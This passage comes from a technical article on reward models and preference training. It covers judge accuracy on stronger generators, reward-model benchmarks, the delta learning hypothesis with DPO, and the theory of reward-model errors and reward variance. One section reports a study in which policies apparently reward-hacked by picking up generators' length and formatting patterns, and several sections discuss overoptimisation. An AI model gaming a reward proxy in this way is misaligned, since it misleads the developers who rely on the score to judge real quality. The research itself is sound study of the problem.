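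Users also ask new questions over time, so the generators are not all that changes. To measure the effect of new questions, the researchers kept the generators fixed and compared accuracy on unseen questions with accuracy on newly sampled answers to training questions. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 maths comparisons, by 4.9 points on average and 10.2 at most. The models without fine-tuning did about equally well on both sets, so the unseen questions weren't harder. Perhaps a judge that has trained on a maths problem partly remembers its answer.

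By this measure, unfamiliar questions lowered the judges' accuracy slightly more than unfamiliar generators did. The two effects also interact. On questions from the training set, the average refresh advantage rises from 4.1 to 6.2 points. The larger figure may be more relevant to reinforcement learning, because developers often train the policy on prompts from the preference data. Bai and colleagues, for example, took 137,000 of their training prompts from that data.

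### From judges to reward models

These results concern judges that compare two maths answers. A reward model scores each response separately, so the order of presentation can't affect it, and guessing gets 50% rather than 25%. Some of the judges' loss of accuracy on strong answers may come from pairs on which their verdict changed with the order. The judges were also trained on GPT-4o's written reasoning, whereas a reward model normally learns only from the labels. The large differences between training recipes suggest that the form of training affects how well a judge adapts.

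The direction of the effect probably carries over, since both systems are language models fine-tuned on a particular set of responses, but the exact numbers may not. The experiment by Hong and colleagues described earlier is closer to the usual case. Their reward model lost about six points of pairwise accuracy on responses from unfamiliar generators, though those generators weren't especially strong.

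In *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained four reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness data, whose responses came from the company's 2022 assistants. The reward models were right 71–75% of the time on held-out pairs from that data. On pairs written by a newer model, Llama 2 7B Chat, their accuracy was 1.4 to 5.0 points lower. The drop is modest, but GPT-4 labelled the new pairs in place of crowdworkers, and the prompts came from the training set. If GPT-4's labels are more consistent than the crowdworkers', they could be hiding part of the loss.

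### Anthropic's results from 2022

Bai and colleagues had seen signs of the problem three years earlier. Their final reward model, trained on all three batches of helpfulness comparisons, was right on 74% of held-out pairs when the responses came from the original assistant, 70% when an early reward model had chosen them from about 16 drafts, and 67% when they came from assistants trained with RLHF. This agrees with their finding, described above, that accuracy falls as the minimum score required of both responses rises.

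The explanations given for the threshold result (harder distinctions, scarce examples and responses close in quality) could all apply to the batches too. But the batch sizes are evidence against scarcity as the main reason accuracy fell from the first batch to the second. The reward model trained on about 52,000 comparisons from the second batch and only 44,000 from the first, yet it was four points less accurate on the second. Scarcity is more plausible for the third batch, which had 22,000 comparisons.

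Closeness in quality alone could explain much of the drop. Suppose that response quality follows a normal distribution and that a perfect selector picks the best of 16 separate drafts for each response in a pair. The selected responses then vary in quality only a little over half as much as ordinary ones. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, a flawless reward model that matches their choices on 74% of ordinary pairs would match them on only about 65% of the selected pairs. The real selector was imperfect, so the true effect should be smaller, but it could easily account for a four-point drop without any fault in the reward model.

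Bai and colleagues chose the pairs for the threshold test by the reward model's own scores, so responses above a high threshold will include a disproportionate number that the model overrates. This would lower accuracy among high-scoring pairs even if the training data covered them well.

The judge experiments separate some of these explanations. Every pair has one correct and one incorrect answer, so a low score can't come from people choosing almost at random between equally good responses. The drop for models without fine-tuning measures how much harder the strong generators' pairs are. The refresh advantage measures the effect of having the right examples, because the two training sets are the same size and cover the same questions. Both are about four points on the maths problems. We can't use these figures to divide up the fall from 74% to 67%, because conversations with an assistant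 have no answer key and how close the responses are in quality matters much more there.

Bai and colleagues also tested their reward models on human writing, including the false account of US elections described earlier. They hired professional writers to produce nearly ideal assistant replies. Crowdworkers saw little difference in quality, preferring the final assistant's replies to the writers' 56% of the time and those of a version trained only for helpfulness 51% of the time. The reward model still typically scored the assistants' replies higher than the writers'. Bai and colleagues think this may be largely because the assistants had overfitted to the reward model, having been trained to produce replies it scored highly. Differences between human writing and the reward model's training data could also have contributed, and this comparison can't separate the two effects.

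### What benchmark accuracy leaves out

Most developers never run tests like these and instead choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. By May 2025 the best-known one, RewardBench, was nearly saturated. Wang and colleagues noted that top models exceeded 95% on it and that some of its pairs mix responses from different models, so a reward model can raise its score by detecting differences in style. They preferred RM-Bench, which takes its good responses from a single strong model, GPT-4o, and creates the bad ones by inserting errors, sometimes changing only one word. The best reward model at the time scored 70.1% overall and 56.1% on the hard pairs. RM-Bench comes closer to testing fine distinctions among strong responses, although the inserted errors may not resemble the mistakes a strong model makes by itself.

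RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, uses mostly unpublished prompts from real users and responses from 20 models. Leading reward models score at least 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. One of its six categories, Ties, tests prompts with several equally correct answers, a case that becomes common as responses improve. If the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the correct colours. A policy trained with such a reward model gains more reward from answering correctly than from favouring one correct colour over another.

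Even on this harder benchmark, a high score didn't identify the best reward model for training. In the PPO experiments mentioned earlier, the policy averaged 54.1 over nine tests before training, and a comparable policy trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 brought the policy to roughly that DPO level.

Results depended much more on whether the reward model and the policy started from the same fine-tuned model. When they didn't, some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy at all. Results were also worse when the reward model's training prompts came from a different collection than the PPO prompts. Malik and colleagues reran the experiments that had mismatched starting models, this time with a weaker KL penalty, and found the same gap. They advise developers to use a top reward model's recipe to train one from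 their own starting model, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

A likely reason is that the reward model in PPO only scores the current policy's responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on a benchmark may mislead when these responses differ substantially from the benchmark's. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, half-trained judges gave better rewards than more accurate versions. The cause is less clear there, because the gold reward's preferences may also shift as the policy changes.

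Average accuracy has another limitation. It gives equal weight to all pairs, while best-of-n selection depends on the few responses that the reward model scores highest. Chen and colleagues therefore propose a metric called RETA, short for "reliable at η", which looks only at these:

RETA(η) = average gold score of the top fraction η, as ranked by the reward model / average gold score of all responses

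A value of 1 means performance no better than choosing at random. To compute the value, Llama 2 7B Chat wrote 256 responses to each of 100 prompts, and GPT-4's ratings served as the gold score. Labelling cost about $200, and anyone can test a new reward model on the same responses without paying for more labels.

For the top quarter of responses, perfect ranking would give a RETA of 1.184. The best of the ten reward models Chen and colleagues tested reached 1.063, about a third of the possible gain. RAFT-3B had by far the highest accuracy on held-out Anthropic pairs, 83.3%, but its RETA of 1.036 was second to last, so a developer who looked only at that accuracy would have picked one of the worst of the ten. On pairs of Llama 2 responses, its accuracy was 60.8%. Chen and colleagues suspect that test data had leaked into its training, which would make the 83.3% meaningless.

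RETA should rise as η shrinks, because stricter selection should leave better responses. For three of the ten reward models, it began to fall instead. One of these, with 0.3 billion parameters, was the best of the ten at picking out the better half or so of the responses but couldn't identify the very best. A 7-billion-parameter model that averages five score outputs did at least as well as a similar model with one output until the selection narrowed to about the top eight of 256, and worse after that. The estimates get noisier as the selection shrinks, so the exact turning points are uncertain. A reward model that gets worse under strict selection may be safer for discarding bad responses than for choosing the best one.

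All the responses in this test came from one fairly weak model, so the RETA results cover only the top of that model's range. A reward model could do well on this test and still fail on responses from a stronger generator. Checking this would require repeating the procedure with a stronger generator and a gold score that is reliable on that generator's best answers.

Held-out accuracy can also overstate how well a reward model does on a different dataset. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, a Llama reward model trained on a weaker model's labels for Anthropic's harmlessness data beat the weaker model by 3.1 points on held-out pairs from the same data, but was no better on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset. Across all the datasets and models, reward models trained in this standard way fell 1.0 point short of a ceiling set by correct labels on their own dataset, and 6.4 points short on the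 others. Correct training labels would have reduced the 6.4-point gap only to 5.2 points. The datasets differ in prompts, response styles and annotators, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the remaining gap comes from the responses.

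## When preferences between weak responses still help a stronger model

The best case against the need for strong responses comes from experiments in which a language model improves by learning from two weaker ones. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter assistant to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training it instead on its standard dataset, which has responses from models of up to 72 billion parameters and rankings by GPT-4o, raised the average to 63.0.

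### Direct preference optimisation

These experiments have no separate reward model. They use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves. Rafailov and colleagues derived it by taking the formula for the optimal policy, given earlier, and solving it for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + c(x)

The prompt offset c(x) doesn't affect the Bradley–Terry loss. The policy can therefore act as its own reward model, with the score s(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). DPO minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on these scores.

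Preference training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. It doesn't require the policy to write like the chosen response, whereas supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen responses does. Under DPO, both responses can become less likely, provided the rejected one falls further. The lost probability then goes to responses outside the pair, some of which may be better than both.

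### Learning from a difference

Geng and colleagues hypothesize that for some natural preference pairs, the chosen response is no better than what the model can already write, so imitating it doesn't help, but preference training on the pair still lifts the model above that response's level. The useful information is in the difference, or delta, between the two responses.

The first experiment used the number of bold section headers, which is easy to count. Before this training, Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 headers per response. SFT on responses with three headers lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which a response with three headers was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a header. Reversing the preference gave an average of 1.1, and using pairs with three headers in both responses gave 6.1, so the increase came from the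 direction of the preference.

The main experiment started from the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B, an open assistant. For each of about 265,000 prompts, a small model wrote the chosen response and an even smaller one from the same family wrote the rejected response. No judge checked the labels. When GPT-4o later labelled the best of these datasets, it agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs. The averages over the 11 benchmarks were:

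| Preference data | Chosen model's own score | Rejected model's own score | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Original Tulu 3 pairs | – | – | 63.0 |

The best pair is less weak than its average suggests. Qwen 2.5 3B beat the student on seven of the 11 benchmarks before the student's training, and it scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark to the student's 31.2. Some of the student's gain may therefore come from learning maths from a model that was better at it. Instruction following gives clearer evidence that weaker responses can help, because both Qwen models scored below the student on the IFEval test (64.0 and 44.2) and the student still improved from 71.3 to 78.6. The smallest pair gives similar evidence on school maths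 problems (GSM8K), where the generators scored 66.2 and 39.2 and the student improved from 76.0 to 79.8.

Geng and colleagues then built datasets from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. The student did better as the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, after which its performance levelled off. Once the chosen responses were as good as the student's own, better ones added little. Two datasets made the student worse. Both paired chosen responses from the largest model, which has 72 billion parameters, with rejected ones from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. After training on these pairs, the student was less likely to write either response. Geng and colleagues suspect that it was unlearning good behaviour, since even the rejected responses were much better than its own.

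Others have reproduced the basic effect. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on pairs of maths solutions from two weak models, without checking any answers. It did about as well as when trained on answer-checked pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, although SFT on the better weak model's solutions made it worse. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the seven model pairs in its main experiments improved two students. But a pair of search agents from another family, ZeroSearch, lowered one student's score by 1.3 points.

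### Why two weak teachers can be enough

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for a much simpler learner. Each input x is a list of d independent, normally distributed numbers. The correct label is 1 if the dot product of x with a fixed vector θ* is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. A model is another vector, θ, which labels inputs by the same rule. Its accuracy depends only on the angle between θ and θ*:

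accuracy = 1 − angle / 180°

Two teachers, θ_c and θ_r, label each input, and the student θ₀ learns to prefer the label from θ_c, the more accurate teacher. If both teachers have length 1, the average training step moves the student in the direction v = θ_c − θ_r. Because θ_c is closer to θ*, part of v points along θ*, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The rest of v comes from the teachers' errors.

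Write α₀, α_c and α_r for the cosines of the angles that the student and the two teachers make with θ*. Training improves the student, with high probability, if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ · (e₀ · e_v)

where e₀ and e_v are the parts of the student (scaled to length 1) and of v that are perpendicular to θ*. The left side is the useful signal. The right side is large only if the teachers' errors reinforce the student's. Random vectors in high dimensions are almost perpendicular, so it's usually close to zero. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of teacher pairs satisfy the condition when d is above 2,000.

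The result assumes that some vector θ* labels everything correctly, that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, and that training stops in time. Language models learn from much the same text, so their errors are probably related. The stopping condition is also strict. In the example, if the errors are exactly perpendicular and every training step equals the average step, the student peaks at about 80.2%. By the time it has moved twice as far as it did to reach the peak, it is back at 80%. If training never stops, it falls towards 57%, below both teachers.

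The proof uses a simplified loss whose average step never shrinks, while DPO's steps get smaller as the policy fits the pairs. The measured gains were also far larger than 0.2 points, so these figures aren't predictions for language models. But the geometry shows why a weak signal can help over a short move and hurt over a long one, since only a small part of v points towards the truth and the student is already mostly right.

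### What a single pair of generators teaches

If the same two models write every pair, quality isn't the only thing that distinguishes chosen from rejected responses. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, a study from October 2026, consider features that should be irrelevant, such as bullet points. Suppose a share p_c of the chosen model's responses have the feature, and a share p_r of the rejected model's. If the two models write independently, then someone who sees only this feature can guess the preferred response with accuracy

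½ + ½ · |p_c − p_r|

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the other in 30%, bullet points alone predict 75% of the labels. Adding more prompts doesn't help, because the gap is a property of the two models. One model might also use more bullet points than the other in maths and fewer in code, so that the overall gap is zero. A policy can still learn both habits, because it takes the prompt as input.

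The second proposition concerns a pool of generators whose roles vary from pair to pair. The signed gaps are averaged before the absolute value is taken, so gaps in opposite directions cancel. The accuracy drops to 50% if the choice between responses depends only on real quality and the feature is unrelated to quality across the pool. If better models generally write longer answers, length will still predict the label.

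To test this, Curci and colleagues started with a preference dataset made for the small model OLMo 2 1B. The dataset's responses came from many models, and a language-model judge had ranked them. They made a second version with the same prompts, in which the chosen response always came from Qwen3 4B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, and trained six models with DPO on each version. The original data improved all six, by 2.2 points on average over seven benchmarks. The Qwen3 version lowered the average by 0.4 points and made three of the six worse.

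With the single pair, length often identified the chosen response, which was longer in 82% of cases, compared with 55% in the original data. Two pairs of OLMo 2 models had no such length bias and still gave poor results. On answers to GSM8K problems, a simple classifier given only formatting, such as bold text and hash marks, ranked a chosen response above a rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of generators and nearly always for another. During training on single pairs, the policies also ranked the training pairs correctly about 27% more often than with the original data, but improved less on benchmarks. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, with the policy learning the generators' patterns as a shortcut. They didn't remove those patterns and retrain, so the evidence is indirect.

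Instead, they added generators. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores and drew each pair from two different tiers, with the higher tier always chosen. The average changes over seven benchmarks, in points, were:

| Trained model | Average of five single pairs | Best single pair | Nine generators | Original data with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.32 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
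| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.64 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.98 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.80 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Data from nine generators beat the average single pair for Qwen2 1.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen1.5 4B, but not for Mistral 7B. It beat the best single pair only for Qwen2 1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, though a developer wouldn't know in advance which pair is best. Much of the improvement was in instruction following. Qwen1.5 4B gained 9.1 points on IFEval and lost 3.1 on GSM8K. The original data did better than the nine-generator data for all four models, but it also used a judge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

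The middle-tier models wrote chosen responses in some pairs and rejected ones in others, which probably matters. When Sun and colleagues mixed the data from three single pairs, the chosen response still always came from the larger model of each family. The student trained on this mix scored 74.9 on reasoning tests, no better than the average from using the three pairs separately (75.1).

It's not clear why a single pair matched judge-ranked data for Geng and colleagues but fell so far short here. Length may be part of the reason, because the chosen responses in Geng and colleagues' best dataset were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones. Most of the models Curci and colleagues used had also already been through full assistant training, while Tulu 3 had only had SFT. But when they trained an SFT-only version of OLMo 2 1B, it gained 4.8 points from the original data and lost 0.1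 on average from single pairs. The 7-billion-parameter version gained 5 points from a single pair in Geng and colleagues' study.

### From policies to reward models

A policy can improve after DPO without having learned a good scoring function. Lee and colleagues' model improved on maths after training on pairs in which the preferred solution had the wrong answer and the rejected one had the right answer. But a reward model that learned to prefer wrong answers to right ones would be a bad guide for further training.

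DPO's score also generalises differently from a normal reward model's. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward model from the same six language models on the same data. The DPO models depended more on exact wording and were usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, but they did as well or better when the test moved to maths and code. *RMGAP* (2026) also reports that the Tulu 3 8B reward model judges responses better than the Tulu 3 8B DPO model. A normal reward model might therefore rely less on hash marks and set phrases than the policies in the single-pair experiments, although its hidden state can also represent style.

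The larger difference is how far the policy moves. Geng and colleagues made one pass over their pairs and chose the training settings by benchmark results. Curci and colleagues took 1,000 steps and had to lower the learning rate for single pairs, because faster training did severe damage. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward model keeps scoring new responses, including some unlike anything either generator wrote. A strong KL penalty would keep the two situations similar, and in theory DPO and KL-penalised reinforcement learning have the same optimum for the same reward. With a weak penalty and a long run, the direction in which the reward model pushes the policy matters much more than the policy's starting knowledge.

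The vector example shows how misleading the usual accuracy test could be here. Whenever the two teachers disagree, v favours the label from θ_c, so a reward model that scores labels using v alone gets 100% accuracy on held-out pairs from these teachers. On new inputs, it picks the correct label 57% of the time. A real reward model starts from a pretrained language model and should do better on new inputs, but high accuracy on pairs from the same two generators wouldn't prove that it does.

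### Explicit reward models trained on weak examples

The clearest success comes from games and simulated robots. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) trained reward networks on ranked examples of poor performance. For one robot, whose task was to run forward as fast as possible, the smallest training set was the worst nine runs from an agent early in its own training. The network assigned a reward to each moment of a run and was trained with a Bradley–Terry loss that compared the total rewards of short clips. It then correctly predicted higher scores for runs much better than those it was trained on. Policies trained on the learned rewards often performed more than twice as well as the best example.

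Running is a favourable case because a good run has more of what makes a mediocre run better than a bad one, and going faster never starts to count against the robot in the simulator. The examples for that task also came from one agent at many stages of learning, so they covered several levels of skill without including a second agent's habits, which the network could have learned instead. Brown and colleagues think the many ranking constraints helped too, because a reward function has to satisfy all of them at once.

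The evidence is thinner for language models. In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) had LLaMA models of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters answer the same requests, and assumed that larger models with better prompts wrote better answers. They trained a reward model on 13,000 pairs of answers ranked this way. They used it to select the best of four answers from the 30-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on the selected answers, and then trained it further with PPO. Human raters preferred the model after PPO in 37.5% of comparisons and the model before PPO in about 26%, and called 36.3% ties.

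So a reward model trained on pairs of weak responses can improve a policy, but this one didn't have to extrapolate far. The top-ranked responses in its training data came from a 30-billion-parameter model, which was larger than the policy. Training was also unstable until Kim and colleagues filtered the labeled pairs, partly with another reward model trained on answers from the question site StackExchange.

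The judge experiments described earlier, which did test on stronger generators, suggest the same thing. Training on weak answers produced most of the available improvement, even though accuracy was lower on strong answers than on weak ones. None of these language experiments tracks a policy as it improves from well below the best training responses to well above them.

### When a learned direction should extrapolate

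Extrapolation should work if the quality that separates better from worse among weak responses also separates good from excellent. The correctness of reasoning steps may be such a quality, and the robot's speed is one, but the number of headers is not. Someone might prefer three headers to two, but nobody wants 81. Neither a policy nor a reward model can learn how many headers are too many from pairs that contain only two and three.

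The preferred responses must also be better on average in the quality being trained, and taking them from the better overall model doesn't guarantee this. Qwen 2.5 3B is a better assistant overall than the 1.5B model, but it is worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), with an average score of 57.6 against 71.1. After training on that pair, the Tulu 3 student's resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues attribute part of this drop to the 3B model's weaker resistance, although the original Tulu 3 data also lowered the student's score, to 79.1. Occasional labeling errors do less harm than consistent errors on a particular kind of prompt, because random errors mostly cancel out.

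Generator habits unrelated to quality should not correlate with the preference labels. Using more generators helps most if each writes both chosen and rejected responses and the pairs cover several levels of quality. Even then, the reward model has to score a strong response higher for its merits. It may not do so for a proof technique that no weak generator used, however many pairs compare ordinary proofs.

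A developer can check some of this with little compute before training a policy. One test is to leave the best generator's responses out of the training data and measure the reward model's accuracy on pairs of those responses. Another is to train a classifier on length and formatting alone, as Curci and colleagues did. If that classifier predicts the labels nearly as well as the reward model, the reward model's held-out accuracy is weak evidence that it recognises quality.

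## Why errors among the best responses matter most in training

Two reward models can make the same number of mistakes and still train very different policies, because optimisation makes some responses common and others very rare. Zhang and colleagues calculated this effect exactly for a simplified case. Once the policy has moved some distance from the starting model, mistakes among the starting model's best responses do far more harm than mistakes among its worst.

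### The theorem

Write r* for the gold reward of a response and r for the reward model's score. Zhang and colleagues assume that the score depends only on the gold reward, through some function f:

r(x, y) = f(r*(x, y))

For a perfect reward model, f(r*) = r*. If f falls over some range, better responses in that range get lower scores. Putting this score into the earlier formula for the optimal policy gives

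π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(f(r*(x, y)) / β)

They also assume that the gold rewards of the starting model's responses to any prompt are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The gold reward is then a rank, so a response at 0.9 beats 90% of what the starting model writes. They justify this by saying that scoring by rank gives the best trade-off between KL divergence and win rate. Win rate here is the chance that the trained policy's response beats a fresh one from the starting model. They also assume that f only rearranges the scores, so every score between 0 and 1 is still equally common, but the high ones may go to the wrong responses.

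Let u be the reward model's score. Before training, u is uniform. Training multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(u/β), so the scores of the trained policy's responses have the density

p(u) = exp(u/β) / Z, where Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1)

The function f has dropped out. For each response, log(π/π₀) equals u/β − log Z, so the KL divergence doesn't depend on f either:

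KL = E[u]/β − log Z

For small β this is close to log(1/β) − 1. A response with score u has gold reward f⁻¹(u), and averaging that over the trained policy's responses gives the win rate:

win rate = ∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) · exp(u/β) du / Z

The KL divergence is the same for every f, so this compares reward models after the policy has moved equally far. The exponential weight determines which errors matter. At 1/β = 50, the KL divergence is 2.9 nats and the weight grows about 148-fold with every tenth of the score range. About 63% of the trained policy's responses then score in the top 2%, and more than 99% score in the top 10%.

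The formula gives the following win rates for several patterns of error, with light optimisation (1/β = 5, or 0.65 nats) and heavier optimisation (1/β = 50). The accuracy column shows accuracy on random pairs of the starting model's responses.

| Error in the reward model | Pairwise accuracy | Win rate at 0.65 nats | Win rate at 2.9 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Top tenth in reverse order | 99% | 0.80 | 0.92 |
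| Top half in reverse order | 75% | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Worst half in reverse order | 75% | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Worst nine-tenths in reverse order | 19% | 0.49 | 0.97 |

Reversing a reward model's ranking of the top half of responses leaves 75% accuracy, as does reversing the worst half. After heavier optimisation, the policy is practically as good as possible if the worst half is reversed, but barely beats the starting model if the top half is. With the top half reversed, more optimisation lowers the win rate from 0.63 to 0.52. This overoptimisation occurs without any random noise in the scores, because the reward model gives its highest score to the starting model's median response and the policy increasingly concentrates there.

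When the reward model reverses the ranking of the top share c of responses, the win rate eventually approaches 1 − c. If only the top tenth were reversed, the win rate would never drop much below 0.90. Zhang and colleagues describe the win rate as collapsing when the reward model is wrong among the best responses, but their formula gives a large drop only when c is large.

They also report that ranking only the top responses correctly is nearly enough. With the top 10% in the right order, the win rate quickly approaches the optimum at moderate KL divergence, and with the top 40% in the right order, it is close throughout. The 10% reward model, shown in the last row of the table, ranks four out of five pairs incorrectly, and light optimisation leaves the policy slightly worse than it started. But at 2.9 nats, the policy almost never produces the responses that the reward model ranks incorrectly.

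### Noise, and a check on real reward models

The function f gives equally good responses equal scores, so it can't represent random noise or a bias towards long answers. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, drop this assumption for best-of-n selection. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses at quantile u of the reward model's scores. The expected quality of the selected response is then

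V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n · uⁿ⁻¹ du

For n = 50, the selected response has an average quantile of 0.98 and the KL bound given earlier is again 2.9 nats, so the weighting closely resembles Zhang and colleagues' at 1/β = 50. Sampling more responses can lower quality only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that higher-scoring responses are worse over that range. An error confined to the top 0.1% of scores can change the best-of-16 result by at most 1.6% of the reward range.

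Whether Q falls at the top depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. Suppose the score is the true quality plus an independent error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a very high score is still good evidence of quality. If they have heavy tails, huge errors are much more common, and a very high score is mostly evidence of a huge error. With enough samples, the selected response is then no better than a random one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a similar result for training with a KL penalty. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies get arbitrarily high scores with almost no gain in true quality.

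Even normally distributed scores can mislead if they vary more for bad responses than for good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider questions with right and wrong answers. If right answers score higher on average (μ) but wrong ones have a larger standard deviation (σ), the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

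n = exp((μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²))

With an average lead of one point and standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.4, that happens at about 23 samples. When Yano and colleagues scored answers with public reward models, right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more.

These failures seem less common in practice than the theory might suggest. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. The top eighth of responses by score was worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation. In the worst cases, the program that Starling-7B or InternLM2-7B scored highest out of 32 was correct about 17 percentage points less often than one chosen at random.

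Ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good as the measure of the top responses at predicting where a limit on n would help. So a reward model that makes errors among the best responses often has poor overall accuracy too, and the sharp contrasts in the table above may be rare. But 32 responses give little evidence about the top 1%, and even less about the top 0.1%.

### The range that the theorem covers

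In the theorem, a response's gold reward is its rank among the starting model's own responses, so an answer far better than anything that model normally writes gets a reward just below 1. At 1/β = 50, only about 5% of the trained policy's responses score in the top 0.1%. A policy whose responses all came from the starting model's best one in a million would have a KL divergence of at least 13.8 nats from that model. The theorem therefore supports taking care to rank a model's own best few percent of responses correctly, but it doesn't establish how a reward model will score responses from a stronger model.

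It also assumes the errors, so it doesn't show whether real reward models make them among the best responses. The scarcity of comparisons between two top responses, described earlier, is one reason to expect that they do. By the same calculation, only about 18 of the 44,000 comparisons in Bai and colleagues' first batch would have both responses in the top 2%, which would supply most of the policy's output at 2.9 nats.

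### What a plateau does to learning

A plateau breaks the assumption that f only rearranges the scores, because it gives many responses the same score. Suppose the reward model is correct up to 0.9 and scores everything above that as 0.9. At the exact optimum for 1/β = 50, the win rate is 0.94. The win rate never exceeds 0.95, however small β becomes, because at best the policy samples evenly from the top tenth of responses. In this idealised case, the plateau limits improvement but doesn't reverse it.

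Reaching the optimum is a separate problem. Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, make a sampled response more likely if it scores above the policy's average and less likely if it scores below. Samples that all score about the same provide little training signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures how much the scores differ using the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores across the policy's responses to one prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independent responses.

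The paper proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times longer. The result holds for the gold reward as well as the reward model's own score, however accurately the reward model ranks responses. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be an arbitrarily slow teacher. For example, it could put every likely response in the right order but separate their scores by tiny amounts. (Best-of-n selection doesn't have this problem, since it uses only the order.)

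To test this, the researchers trained five reward models for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using another reward model, ArmoRM, as gold. The five differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy itself. A sixth was the gold reward with its differences compressed and its ranking unchanged. After the researchers had put all the rewards on a common scale, four of these and the gold reward compared as follows:

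| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half of pairs from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| No pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed gold reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed gold reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), training on one of the trained reward models raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. Across the six reward models, the gain in gold reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy, and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The artificial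 sixth model helps to explain the negative sign.

The advantage of high variance is mainly speed. In longer runs with a trained reward model, the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Training with the more accurate reward models also reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence.

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a plateau can appear during training. The flat function from the earlier example gives every response with five or more correct points a score of 5. If a policy writes responses with two, three, four and five points equally often, the reward variance is 1.25. If it improves to writing responses with six, seven, eight and nine points equally often, the variance is zero, although the responses differ in quality as much as before.

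### Differences that should be ignored

Even where scores plateau, small differences will probably remain, perhaps because of wording or length, and some algorithms enlarge them. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), for instance, compares several responses to the same prompt and usually divides their scores by the group's standard deviation. A meaningless spread of 0.01 points can then change the policy as much as a meaningful spread of one point.

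*Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes useful variance in reward, between responses of different quality, from harmful variance, between equally good ones. When the task was to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019, one reward model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, though both had won titles there that year. It gave Jack Sock, who hadn't won one that year, −18.8, slightly higher than Farah.

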